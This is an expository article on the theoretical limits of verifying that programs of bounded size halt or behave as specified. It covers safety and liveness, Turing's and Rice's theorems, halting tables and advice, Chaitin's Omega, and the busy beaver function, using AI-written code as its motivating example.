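# Limits of verifying termination and behaviour for AI-written programs of bounded size

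## Programs, halting and what a verifier is asked to show

Program verification means proving that a program behaves as its users want on every possible run, not only on the runs somebody has tried. One limit on verification goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936: no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. This limit concerns all programs at once. What it implies for a single program, or for programs below a fixed length, is a separate question that matters in practice now that AI systems write code.

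Suppose an AI system writes a thirty-line program that deletes old log files from a server every night. Whoever installs it wants to know that the program finishes every time it runs and never deletes a file outside the log folder. A *specification* is a formal statement of requirements like these, which say what a program must do or must never do. A *verifier* is a procedure, usually itself a program, that tries to show that a given program meets a given specification.

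### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms *safety property* and *liveness property*, which are still used. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "no file outside the log folder disappears". A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "the program finishes". An observer can point to the moment when a program deletes the wrong file, but failing to finish does not happen at any particular moment.

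Exact definitions came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. For a property P they then define:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has at least one continuation that lies in P.

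Termination is a liveness property, since a log cleaner that has been running for a year may still finish tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as "finishes within 1,000 steps", makes it a safety property, because a run of 1,001 steps permanently violates it.

Most real specifications combine safety and liveness. "The program stops with a correctly sorted list" combines the safety property that it never stops with a wrong list and the liveness property that it stops. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain all runs except those in S but not in P. The runs common to S and L are exactly the runs in P. L is also a liveness property, because if some finite beginning of a run had no continuation in L, removing all its continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that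 still contained P.

Neither half is much use alone. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An empty program, for example, deletes no files, so it also fails to delete the old logs.

### A machine small enough to follow by hand

Theorems about all programs require a fixed definition of a program, and the usual choice is the *Turing machine*. It has a tape, a head and a finite table of rules. The tape is a row of cells, infinite in both directions, and each cell holds one symbol from a small alphabet. If the alphabet is just 0 and 1, 0 counts as blank. The head is over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many *states*, which work roughly like line numbers in a program. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which entry in the table applies. The entry either halts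 the machine or gives a symbol to write, a direction in which to move one cell, and the next state. The *input* is whatever is on the tape at the start, and the machine *halts* on that input if it stops after finitely many steps. Although this model is crude, every program in an ordinary programming language has an equivalent Turing machine.

Here is a table with two states, A and B.

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
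|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape. In the run below, bold type marks the cell under the head.

| Step | State and symbol read | Tape after the step | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 0 **0** 0 | A |
| 1 | A reads 0 | 0 0 1 **0** | B |
| 2 | B reads 0 | 0 0 **1** 1 | A |
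| 3 | A reads 1 | 0 **0** 1 1 | B |
| 4 | B reads 0 | **0** 1 1 1 | A |
| 5 | A reads 0 | 1 **1** 1 1 | B |
| 6 | B reads 1 | 1 **1** 1 1 | halted |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) lists six as the most steps that a halting machine with two states and two symbols can take from a blank tape. This count includes the final halting step, as in the table.

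If one entry is changed so that state B, on reading 1, writes 1, moves right and stays in B, the first five steps are as before. After three more, the head is in state B on the blank cell just right of a block of four 1s. Five steps later it is on the next blank cell, again in state B, and the block has grown by one. The same five moves then repeat without end, which proves that this machine never halts.

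### What watching a run can settle

Nobody could have learned that by watching the machine run. A run that ends shows that the machine halts, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the run, but a run still in progress doesn't show whether the machine will ever halt.

A program can eventually detect one kind of endless run by comparing the machine's *configurations*, each made up of the state, the head position and the tape contents. A machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat the same loop forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, therefore locate the difficulty in the runs that neither stop nor repeat a configuration. The altered machine above has such a run, since its block of 1s keeps growing, although in that case it was easy to prove that the machine never halts.

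No method can recognise every endless run. If one could, it could be run alongside any program until either the program stopped or the method reported that it never would. This would make halting decidable for all programs, which is impossible.

### Turing's diagonal argument

Programs are text, so one program can take another as input, or take its own text. Suppose there were a procedure H that, given any program p and any input x, always answered correctly whether p halts on x. Write a new program q that takes a program p as its input and does the following:

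1. It calls H to find out whether p halts when p's own text is the input.
2. If the answer is yes, q enters an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, q halts at once.

When q runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs "halts" for that run and halts if H outputs "does not halt". H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

The program that H fails on consists of H itself plus a few lines, so it is longer than H. The argument therefore does not rule out a procedure that is correct only for programs shorter than itself, which is why a bound on program size matters.

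Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor the proof above in Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers*, whose machines print digits forever and have no provision for stopping. They trace the proof to a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the phrase "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he proved two closely related results.

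One of these, which Hamkins and Nenu call the printing problem, is whether a program will ever print a given symbol. It is the log-folder question in another form. Any program that touches no files can be changed so that it deletes a forbidden file just before it would stop. The changed program deletes the file exactly when the original halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will delete the file could therefore always tell whether a program halts.

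Turing's other problem is to decide whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. A server that must keep answering requests needs a similar property. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that prints a digit for each new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two) it finds. It prints for ever if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs. The general problem is strictly harder than halting, because even a procedure given the correct answer to every halting question could not decide it.

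### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to almost any question about what programs compute. In its textbook form, Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Such a property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one does not. The theorem states that no algorithm correctly decides such a non-trivial property for every program.

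The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Suppose D decides the property P, and a program that never outputs anything lacks P. (If it has P, work with the opposite property.) Let b be a program that has P. To find out whether a program a halts on an input i, write a program t that runs a on i, discards the result, and then behaves like b on t's own input. If a halts on i, t computes the same thing as b and so has P; if a runs forever, t never outputs anything and so lacks P. Running D on the text of t would therefore determine whether a halts on i, without anyone having to run t.

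Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what programs compute. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop or is under thirty lines long, which a text search can check. It also does not cover speed, such as whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, which can be checked by running it. Actions along the way, such as deleting a file, fall under the theorem only if they are counted as output, but the printing problem covers them either way.

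Rice stated his theorem for the whole set of values that a program produces over all its inputs. He also showed that questions about this set stay undecidable even if a verifier admits only programs known to halt on every input. The verifier can find out what such a program does on any single input by running it, but this does not settle questions about the whole set.

### One program, programs up to a given size, all programs

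These theorems rule out a general method that works for every program, but people often read them as statements about a particular program. For example, the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* concludes that one AI agent could not learn from another's source code what decision procedure it uses. The first reply pointed out that a program consisting of "return 0" provably halts. Rice himself wrote in 1953 that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

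Whether a given program halts on a given input has a fixed answer. One of the two trivial procedures "print yes" and "print no" is therefore correct, so the term "undecidable" does not apply to a single case. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) blurs this point when it writes that for some programs "no method will work". The correct answer may still be unknown, and finding it may take anything from a glance to new mathematics. For example, a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and halts at the first that is not the sum of two primes will halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

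Only finitely many programs fit within a given size limit, so a finite table of correct answers for them exists, whether or not anyone can write it down.

For all programs of every size, Turing's argument and Rice's theorem apply, and no single algorithm will do.

Considering only a single program does not by itself make halting easier to decide if the input can be any length. A *universal* machine is a single program that can run any other program supplied as input, as the interpreter of a programming language does. Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem for one such machine, taken over all its possible inputs, is as hard as the halting problem for all programs. Researchers who study small machines usually avoid this problem by starting every machine on a blank tape, so that any data the program needs must be part of the program and count towards its size.

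### What a verifier may answer

A *decider* gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program in its range. For example, running a program on a given input for 1,000 steps decides whether it stops within 1,000 steps on that input. A *partial decider* is never wrong but may answer "don't know". An example is a tool that runs a program for up to an hour, reports if it halts or repeats a configuration, and otherwise answers "don't know".

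A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it certifies every true claim in its range. Neither property is enough on its own, since a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound, and one that certifies all claims, including false ones, is complete. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers and is both sound and complete for a non-trivial property of what programs compute, over all programs. A designer therefore has to accept some risk of certifying false claims, leave some correct programs uncertified, or restrict the range of the verifier.

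Someone about to install code usually chooses to keep soundness and accept "don't know" as an answer. The diagonal argument shows that a sound verifier must give this answer for some programs that halt. Let H now be a sound partial decider that always returns "yes", "no" or "don't know", and let q halt if H returns "no" or "don't know" and loop if H returns "yes". When q is run with its own text, "yes" and "no" would both be wrong, so H must return "don't know", and q then halts. Anyone who knows that H is sound can work this out, so a person or a different verifier may be able to tell that q halts even though H cannot.

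### Size in states and in bits

A bound on program size requires a way to measure size. Work on small Turing machines counts states. *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)* (2026) uses a typical convention, in which an n-state machine has n working states plus a halting state. Programmers count bits or bytes.

The conversion follows from the size of the table. A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n entries. Each entry either halts the machine or combines one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of n next states, which makes 4n + 1 possibilities. There are thus (4n + 1)^(2n) different tables, and singling out one of them takes about

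2n × log₂(4n + 1) bits.

For two states this comes to 13 bits, for five states to 44, and for six states to 56, or seven bytes. These figures are slightly too high, because many tables describe the same machine under different state names. In a six-state machine, the five states other than the starting one can be named in 120 ways, which accounts for about seven of the 56 bits.

By the same formula, if the log cleaner's thirty lines take up 1,000 bytes, they hold about as much information as the table of a 380-state machine. This compares only their lengths. A Turing machine has no built-in instruction for adding two numbers or listing a folder, so it might need many more than 380 states to do the same job.

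## Why halting is decidable for programs of bounded length

Suppose the programs of a programming language are strings of bits, and each is run without input. There are 2^k strings of length k, so there are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits. Each either halts or does not, counting a string that is not a valid program as not halting. Listing the answers in order, with 1 for halting and 0 for not halting, gives a table of 2^(n+1) − 1 bits. A program that contains this table and looks up its input there always halts with the correct answer, so it decides halting for all programs of at most n bits.

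The same argument works for every n. Valmari (2013) states in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* that for any halting tester and any size, there is another tester that is correct on everything up to that size and behaves like the original on anything larger. Valmari adds that this tester exists even if nobody knows which table is the right one.

For n = 2 there are seven strings and therefore 2^7 = 128 possible tables. A person could write all 128 lookup programs in an afternoon. The existence proof shows that one of them is the decider, but it doesn't identify which one.

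No algorithm can produce the right table for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any program p halts by measuring its length, generating the table for that length, and looking up p. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. So for every n there is a decider for the programs of at most n bits, but no single algorithm can compute that decider from n for every n. This is called *non-uniform decidability*.

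### All two-state machines in six steps

Such a decider is known for very small Turing machines. There are (4 × 2 + 1)^4 = 6,561 machines with two states and two symbols. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol machine that halts when started on a blank tape, and BB(2) = 6. A two-state machine that is still running after its sixth step will therefore never halt, so running each of the 6,561 machines for six steps is enough to decide whether it halts.

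| Step | Machines that halt at this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 729 |
| 2 | 324 | 1,053 |
| 3 | 72 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 26 | 1,151 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,155 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,165 |

The first two rows are easy to check. A machine halts at step 1 if state A halts when it reads 0. The other three entries can be anything, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 machines. To halt at step 2, state A must switch to state B when it reads 0, which it can do in four ways (two symbols to write and two directions), and B must halt when it reads 0. The remaining two entries can be anything, which gives 4 × 81 = 324 machines.

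The other 5,396 machines never halt, but running them for six steps does not prove this, because a machine that is still running could halt later. Of these, 4,096 have no halting entry in their tables, so they cannot halt. The other 1,300 have a halting entry but never reach it. In 868 of them, state A on reading 0 moves one cell and stays in A, so the machine keeps crossing blank cells in the same direction forever. The remaining 432 need other arguments. All these proofs are needed to establish that BB(2) is 6, and hence that six steps are enough to decide whether any of these machines halts.

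### Compressing the table to a single number

The table of answers contains far less information than its length suggests. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin points out in *From Philosophy to Program Size* that anyone who knows exactly how many of N programs halt can work out which ones do:

1. Run all N programs in parallel, one step of each, then a second step of each, and so on.
2. Count the programs that have stopped.
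3. When the count reaches the known total, end the procedure. Every program still running will run for ever.

Of the 6,561 two-state machines, 1,165 halt. Someone who knew this number but not BB(2) could run all the machines in parallel until the 1,165th halts, during step 6, and would then know that the others never halt. Storing the count takes 13 bits, compared with 6,561 bits for a full table of which machines halt.

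The number of programs of at most n bits that halt is between 0 and 2^(n+1) − 1, so it fits in n + 1 bits. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) uses this number as a compact encoding of the halting table. The log cleaner is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. For programs up to that size, the table has more than 10^2408 entries, while the number takes 8,001 bits.

The count of halting programs must be exact. If it is one too high, the procedure waits for ever for one more program to halt. If it is one too low, the procedure stops early and reports that some program runs for ever when it would have halted. Running the programs until the claimed number have halted confirms that the count is not too high, but no comparable test confirms that it is not too low.

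A number like this is a form of *advice*, which is extra information that a procedure is given and does not have to compute. Advice depends only on the size of the input, so the same number works for every program of at most n bits.

### A busy beaver as advice

The longest-running program that halts can also serve as advice. We run it until it halts, counting its steps, then run the program in question for the same number of steps. If that program has not stopped by then, it never will. Aaronson (2020) notes in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that an n-state machine that runs for BB(n) steps takes on the order of n log n bits to write down and is enough to decide whether any machine with up to n states halts. The five-state champion fits in 44 bits. BusyBeaverWiki's *Busy Beaver Frontier* records that bbchallenge, an online collaboration, proved in 2024 that BB(5) = 47,176,870, so those 44 bits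 are enough to decide which of about 17 trillion five-state machines halt.

BB(n) outgrows every computable function, so the champion's running time soon becomes too long to write out in digits, but the champion is a short description of it. Chaitin, Arslanov and Calude (1995) state more generally, in *Program-Size Complexity Computes the Halting Problem*, that if an n-bit program halts, its number of steps can be described in at most n bits plus a constant. The description consists of the program and an instruction to count its steps.

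### Chaitin's Omega

The number of halting programs of at most 10 bits can't be used to decide which 11-bit programs halt. Chaitin found a single infinite sequence of bits whose first n bits are enough to decide halting for all programs of at most n bits, for every n. His construction requires *self-delimiting* programs, in which the machine can determine from the bits it has read where the program ends, so no halting program is the beginning of another.

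Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, describes it by a thought experiment. Start a universal machine and toss a coin whenever it needs the next bit of its program. Omega, written Ω, is the probability that the machine eventually halts. A particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

The value depends on the universal machine, so there is really a whole family of Omegas.

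Suppose the first three binary digits of Ω are 101. Then Ω is at least 0.625 and less than 0.75. Suppose we run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. The total rises towards Ω and eventually reaches 0.625. If a program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to 0.75 or more, which is impossible. All programs of up to three bits that are still running will therefore run for ever. The same reasoning works for the first n digits and programs of up to n bits.

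According to Barmpalias, the first n bits of Ω cannot be used to decide halting for programs more than a constant number of bits longer than n. Conversely, a complete halting table for programs of up to n bits gives only about the first n − 2 log₂ n bits of Ω, because many longer programs, each contributing very little, can together change an earlier digit. For example, *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* found all halting programs of up to 84 bits for a specific machine but established only the first 64 bits of that machine's Ω, and even these required a separate proof that longer programs could not affect them.

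Once the longest running time for programs of at most n bits is known, little further advice is needed to find the longest running time for n + 1. Aaronson reports a proof, due to Chaitin, that O(log n) further bits are enough (at most some constant times log n, for large n). *evolving busy beavers* (2025) reduces this to O(log log n) for almost all n. The method uses a program of exactly n bits that contains a guess k, runs all programs of n + 1 bits and halts when k of them have halted. Because the longest running time for n bits is known, we can find out whether this program halts, and so whether at least k programs of n + 1 bits do. Trying larger and larger guesses determines how many programs of n + 1 bits halt, except for the last few digits of that number, which do not fit in an n-bit program and are supplied as the advice. The method does not help for Turing machines measured in states,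 where Aaronson's bound remains O(n) bits.

### Why the short form takes so long to use

All these kinds of advice replace an enormous table with a few bits, but they all require waiting until the last halting program has stopped. No computable function of n bounds this wait. If one did, a decider could do without advice by running any program for that long and reporting whether it had stopped. By one calculation that Barmpalias cites, the first 7,780 bits of one version of Ω determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but extracting the answer would take an unrealistically long computation.

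One might hope for a compromise, with somewhat longer advice and a tolerable wait. A theorem that Barzdins published in 1968 rules this out in general. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, restate it for sets of numbers that a program can list one after another, in any order. The set of halting programs is of this kind, since one can run all programs in parallel and list each as it stops. The theorem has two parts:

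- If N is known, log₂ N bits plus a constant are enough to reproduce the first N yes-or-no answers about membership in such a set.
- For some such sets, every computable time limit t has a constant c > 0 such that any description from which a machine can reproduce the first N answers within t(N) steps is at least c × N bits long.

The second part also applies to halting tables in any language that allows raw data at the end of a program. For any set of Barzdins's kind, a program can list the set and halt if the number attached to it appears. With the number attached, the program is only a constant number of bits longer than the number itself, so the halting table contains the answers for the set. A short, fast description of the table would give a short, fast description of those answers, which the theorem rules out.

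Even with a time limit as large as a tower of a thousand exponentials, the advice must therefore still be some fixed fraction of the full table's length. The fraction depends on the time limit and may be very small, but the table doubles in length with each extra bit of program size, so the advice must grow at the same rate.

### How short a decider can be

A decider that uses the count consists of n + 1 bits of advice, a note of n itself and a fixed set of instructions, so it is only slightly longer than the programs it covers. It cannot be much shorter. Let D be any decider for programs of at most n bits, and build a program P that does the following:

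1. It goes through all strings of at most n bits and calls D on each.
2. It runs every program for which D returned "halts" until that program stops, and records what it printed.
3. It prints the first string, in order of length, that is not in the record, and halts.

If D is right, P prints a string that no program of at most n bits prints, so P must be longer than n bits.

This argument has one possible gap, because a P of at most n bits would reach its own text in step 1. If D returned "halts" for it, P would start a copy of itself, which would start another copy, and P would never finish. If D returned "does not halt", P would skip its own text, work through the others and halt. D would be wrong in both cases, so if D is correct, P must have more than n bits.

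P consists of D, the number n and some instructions that stay the same for all n. Writing n with a marker for where it ends takes about 2 log₂ n bits. If the fixed instructions take c bits, then

length of D > n − 2 log₂ n − c.

Valmari proves a slightly sharper lower bound, n minus a constant, on the length of testers that answer correctly up to size n and return "don't know" for everything larger. P can find n by trying longer and longer strings on such a tester, so P doesn't have to contain n. The proof also compares running times instead of printed strings. P simulates every halting program of up to n bits, so it runs longer than any of them and cannot be one of them. For self-delimiting programs, Valmari reports that the smallest tester of this kind is within a constant of n bits long, so the count is essentially the best possible compression.

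For programs the size of the log cleaner, 2 log₂ n is only 26 bits, and c matters much more. In an everyday programming language, c could easily be a few thousand bits, which would make the bound trivial for five-state machines, at 44 bits each. The bound matters when n is large. For example, a verifier that always answered correctly whether programs of up to one megabyte halt would itself have to take up nearly a megabyte.

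A small program also cannot get around the bound by generating a large decider. If a program G prints the decider D, then G plus an instruction to run its output is also a decider, so G must also be about n bits long. A system therefore cannot build a decider for programs much longer than its own code and data, however long it computes, unless it receives more information from outside. This limit matters when a program has to verify a successor larger than itself.

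### Why "don't know" escapes the bound

The bound does not apply to partial deciders, which may return "don't know". Suppose D is a partial decider and P runs only the programs for which D returns "halts". P then prints a string that none of those programs prints. There is no contradiction, because P may be a program for which D returns "don't know".

A short partial decider can certify programs of any length. In an ordinary programming language, for example, a tool of a few kilobytes can check that a program has no loops, recursion or calls to outside code, and so certify that it halts. This covers infinitely many programs, some far longer than the tool.

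Valmari also shows that no single program defeats every sound tester. If a tester returns "don't know" for some program, another tester can first compare its input with that program, return the correct answer if they match, and otherwise behave like the original. The new tester fails on some other program, which a similar patch can handle, and so on without end. Every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, although for any given program some tester gives the correct answer. Each patch makes the tester larger. A tester with enough patches to cover every program of at most n bits would be a decider for that range, so the lower bound would apply to it.

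### Halting and the class P/poly

Complexity theorists study advice together with a limit on running time. The class *P/poly* contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the input length n) if it gets an advice string of polynomial length for each n. According to the lecture notes from Boston University, a uniform model of computation uses the same algorithm for inputs of every length, while a non-uniform one can use a different algorithm for each length.

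P/poly contains an undecidable problem. MIT's *Non Uniform Computation* defines a version of the halting problem called UHALT, whose inputs are in unary, so a string of n ones stands for the number n. The string belongs to UHALT if the binary digits of n encode a machine and an input on which that machine halts. Each length has only one string of ones, so one bit of advice per length gives the answer. Slides from the University of Illinois note that even one-bit advice can be uncomputable, and UHALT is an example.

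The result depends entirely on the unary encoding, which makes the input so long that one advice bit per length is enough. A program of 56 bits becomes a string of up to 2^56 ones, or about 7 × 10^16. Together, the advice bits for all lengths up to that point are again the full halting table.

Barzdins's theorem implies that the halting problem, for programs written in the ordinary way, is not in P/poly. If it were, a polynomial number of advice bits would cover every length up to n, and running the polynomial-time algorithm on every string of at most n bits would produce the whole halting table within a computable time limit. But any description that produces the table within a computable time limit needs some fixed fraction of 2^(n+1) bits, which exceeds any polynomial for large n. Without the time limit, n + 1 bits are enough.

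### Is bounded decidability a trivial result?

One could object that "halting is decidable for programs of at most 1,000 bytes" is trivial, because there is a vast but finite number of possible tables listing which of these programs halt, and one of them must be correct. The same argument makes halting decidable for any single program, since either "print yes" or "print no" must be correct.

The objection is correct about existence. The argument for the table doesn't use anything about halting, so it works equally well for any property that each program either has or lacks, including properties much harder to decide than halting. For a fixed size, "decidable" only means that the list of questions is finite. The results on length, however, do use something specific to halting, namely that anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt. This allows a count of n + 1 bits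 to replace a table of 2^(n+1) − 1 bits. An arbitrary table of that length could not be replaced this way.

Someone who wants to install the log cleaner needs more than the knowledge that a decider exists. They need the decider itself, an answer soon enough to be useful, and some reason to believe it. The last requirement is the most awkward for halting tables, because a "never halts" entry needs a proof, and without one, a correct table looks the same as a table with an error. For large enough n, no fixed, sound set of axioms can prove every such entry, as Aaronson shows for the values of BB(n).

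Advice can meet these demands when someone can work it out and check it in advance. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers normally uses randomly chosen trial values and has a small chance of error. For numbers of up to 32 bits, though, mathematicians have shown that the trial values 2, 7 and 61 always give the right answer, so a programmer can put them into the code and get a fast test without errors. The number six is also advice that can be checked in advance, for two-state Turing machines, because the proofs for the 5,396 machines that never halt are short enough for one person to check.

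## The busy beaver function: how long a short program can run

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in *On Non-Computable Functions* (1962) as a very simple example of a function that no program can compute. Its value for n is the largest score among all n-state, two-symbol Turing machines that eventually halt when started on a blank tape. The definition relies only on the principle that a non-empty finite set of non-negative whole numbers has a largest member.

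Radó scored the machines in two ways (Michel, 2009, *The Busy Beaver Competition*). S(n) is the largest number of steps any of the halting machines takes, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s any of them leaves on the tape. BB(n) used to mean Σ(n), but most researchers now use it for S(n).

The two-state machine traced earlier has the top score on both counts, with six steps and four 1s. With five states, however, one machine leaves 4,098 ones, as many as the champion, but halts after 11,798,826 steps, while the champion runs about four times as long.

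### Why an upper bound would solve the halting problem

Six steps are enough to decide whether any two-state machine halts, and BB(n) steps are enough for any n-state machine. A smaller number would not be enough, because anyone who stopped earlier would see the champion still running and might wrongly conclude that it never halts.

An overestimate of BB(n) would also work, since it only makes the wait longer than necessary. The method also covers machines with an input because, as Ord (2024) points out in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, l extra states can write an input of l symbols onto the blank tape before the original machine starts. A computable upper bound on BB(n), however loose, would therefore make the halting problem decidable for all machines and inputs, which is impossible.

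### Why BB(n) outgrows every computable function

This argument leaves a gap. It shows that no computable function stays above BB(n), but a computable function might still overtake it now and then, infinitely often. Aaronson gives a short proof that this cannot happen either. Let f be any computable function. For each n, build a machine that starts on a blank tape and does the following:

1. It writes the number n on the tape in binary.
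2. It computes f(n).
3. It counts down from f(n) to zero and halts.

The countdown alone takes at least f(n) steps, so the whole run takes more than f(n) steps. The instructions for computing f and counting down are the same for every n, and only the part that writes n grows, roughly in proportion to the number of binary digits in n.

Suppose the fixed part takes 1,000 states and each binary digit of n takes two. For n = 1,100, which has 11 binary digits, the machine has 1,022 states, so BB(1,022) is greater than f(1,100). BB(1,100) is larger still, because an extra state can always delay a machine's start by one step. The same reasoning works for every larger n, since the number of digits grows much more slowly than n. BB(n) is therefore greater than f(n) from some point on.

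No computable function can bound even the logarithm of BB(n) from above. If a computable g(n) were always at least log₂ BB(n), then 2^g(n) would be a computable upper bound on BB(n), and none exists. Ord notes that the same holds after taking n logarithms in a row, because a program can undo them with n exponentiations.

### The five known values

| States | Most steps, BB(n) | Most 1s, Σ(n) | Who proved it |
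|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | trivial |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Radó and Shen Lin |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | Radó and Shen Lin |
| 4 | 107 | 13 | Allen Brady |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 4,098 | bbchallenge |

(The counts of 1s follow Radó in letting a machine write a symbol on its final step.)

Until 1989, the longest known run of a five-state machine was far shorter than BB(5). Michel lists records of 435 steps in 1972, 7,707 in 1974, 134,467 in 1982 and 2,133,492 in 1984. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989. Each record proved only that BB(5) was at least that large. To show that BB(5) was no larger than the last record, bbchallenge had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps runs for ever.

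### Arrow notation

The numbers for six states are too large for ordinary powers. Researchers write them in a notation by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is exponentiation, so 2↑3 = 2^3 = 8. Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, an operation called *tetration*, and the number on the right gives the height of the tower:

- 2↑↑2 = 2^2 = 4
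- 2↑↑3 = 2^(2^2) = 16
- 2↑↑4 = 2^16 = 65,536
- 2↑↑5 = 2^65,536, a number of 19,729 digits

The growth is faster with tens. 10↑↑2 is 10 billion, and 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros, which would fill a stack of paper a thousand feet high, according to Quanta Magazine.

Three arrows denote *pentation*, which is repeated tetration. For example, 2↑↑↑3 = 2↑↑(2↑↑2) = 2↑↑4 = 65,536, and 2↑↑↑4 is a tower of 65,536 twos. Heights can also be fractional, so 10↑↑8.1 lies between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine.

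### Six states

The best lower bound for six states is about

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1.

This is read from the right. The number 10↑↑8.1 is the height of a tower of tens, that tower's value is the height of a second tower, and the second tower's value is the bound. A pseudonymous contributor to bbchallenge, mxdys, found the machine in June 2025, about a week after setting a record of roughly 10↑↑11,010,000. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the same champion at the start of November 2026, but the bound may yet rise because hundreds of six-state machines remain unsettled.

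One extra state makes such a difference because of how the record machines work. Shawn Ligocki, a software engineer who has held several of the records, describes their common plan in a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. The machine applies a fast-growing function to a number stored on its tape, then tests the remainder after a division. It halts on one particular remainder and otherwise repeats the process. The function is essentially multiplication in the five-state champion, exponentiation in the best six-state machine of 2022, and tetration in the current champion. Loops can produce all of these, since repeated addition gives multiplication and repeated multiplication gives exponentiation.

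### Where waiting becomes hopeless

A computer that simulates 100 million steps a second finishes the five-state champion's run in about half a second. Anyone who knows BB(5) can therefore decide whether any five-state machine halts by simulating it for that long.

No physical computer could run the six-state busy beaver step by step until it halts. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter in the observable universe and multiplies by the universe's age.

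In 2000, Marxen and Buntrock found a six-state machine that runs for more than 6.12 × 10^119 steps. At one operation per step, it would use up most of Lloyd's total. Another machine they found that year runs for more than 10^925 steps, which far exceeds that total. 10↑↑3 is larger than 10^120, and the current bound for BB(6) is so far above 10^120 that faster hardware makes no noticeable difference. A computer that performed 10^120 steps every second would need 10^9,999,999,880 seconds to run even 10↑↑3 steps.

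Researchers used simulators to show that these machines halt without running every step. The simulators prove general rules about a machine, for example that one tape pattern always turns into another after a certain number of steps, and use them to skip ahead. For the 2022 champion, according to BusyBeaverWiki, the simulator also had to work out the remainders when numbers far too large to write down are divided by 3. A proof can therefore show that a machine halts even if its run would outlast the universe, but BB(6) is too large for anyone to determine whether every six-state machine halts just by running it.

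### The same comparison in bits

The number of states is a coarse measure of program length. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) uses an encoding in which a six-state machine takes 60 bits and a seven-state machine takes 70. The earlier figure of 56 bits for six states is lower because it leaves out rounding up within each table entry. Tromp then asks how large a number programs of the same length can represent in the *lambda calculus*, a language devised by the logician Alonzo Church around 1930 that consists only of functions.

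A program in this language is a *term*. Running it means substituting arguments into functions until there is nothing left to substitute. The result is the term's *normal form*, and a term that reaches one has in effect halted. Three rules turn terms into bits:

- A function is 00 followed by its body.
- Applying one term to another is 01 followed by the two terms.
- A variable is a row of 1s closed by a 0, where the number of 1s shows which surrounding function the variable belongs to.

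The shortest complete program is 0010, the function that returns its argument unchanged. The language has no built-in numbers, so two has to be written as the function that applies another function twice, which takes 16 bits.

The lambda version of the busy beaver function, BBλ(n), is the size in bits of the largest normal form that any term of exactly n bits reaches. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* gives these values, among others:

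| Length in bits | Largest normal form in bits |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 160 |
| 34 | 327,686 |
| 36 | more than 5.7 × 10^77 |
| 40 | about 10↑↑↑16 |
| 41 | 5 × 3^(3^85) + 6 |

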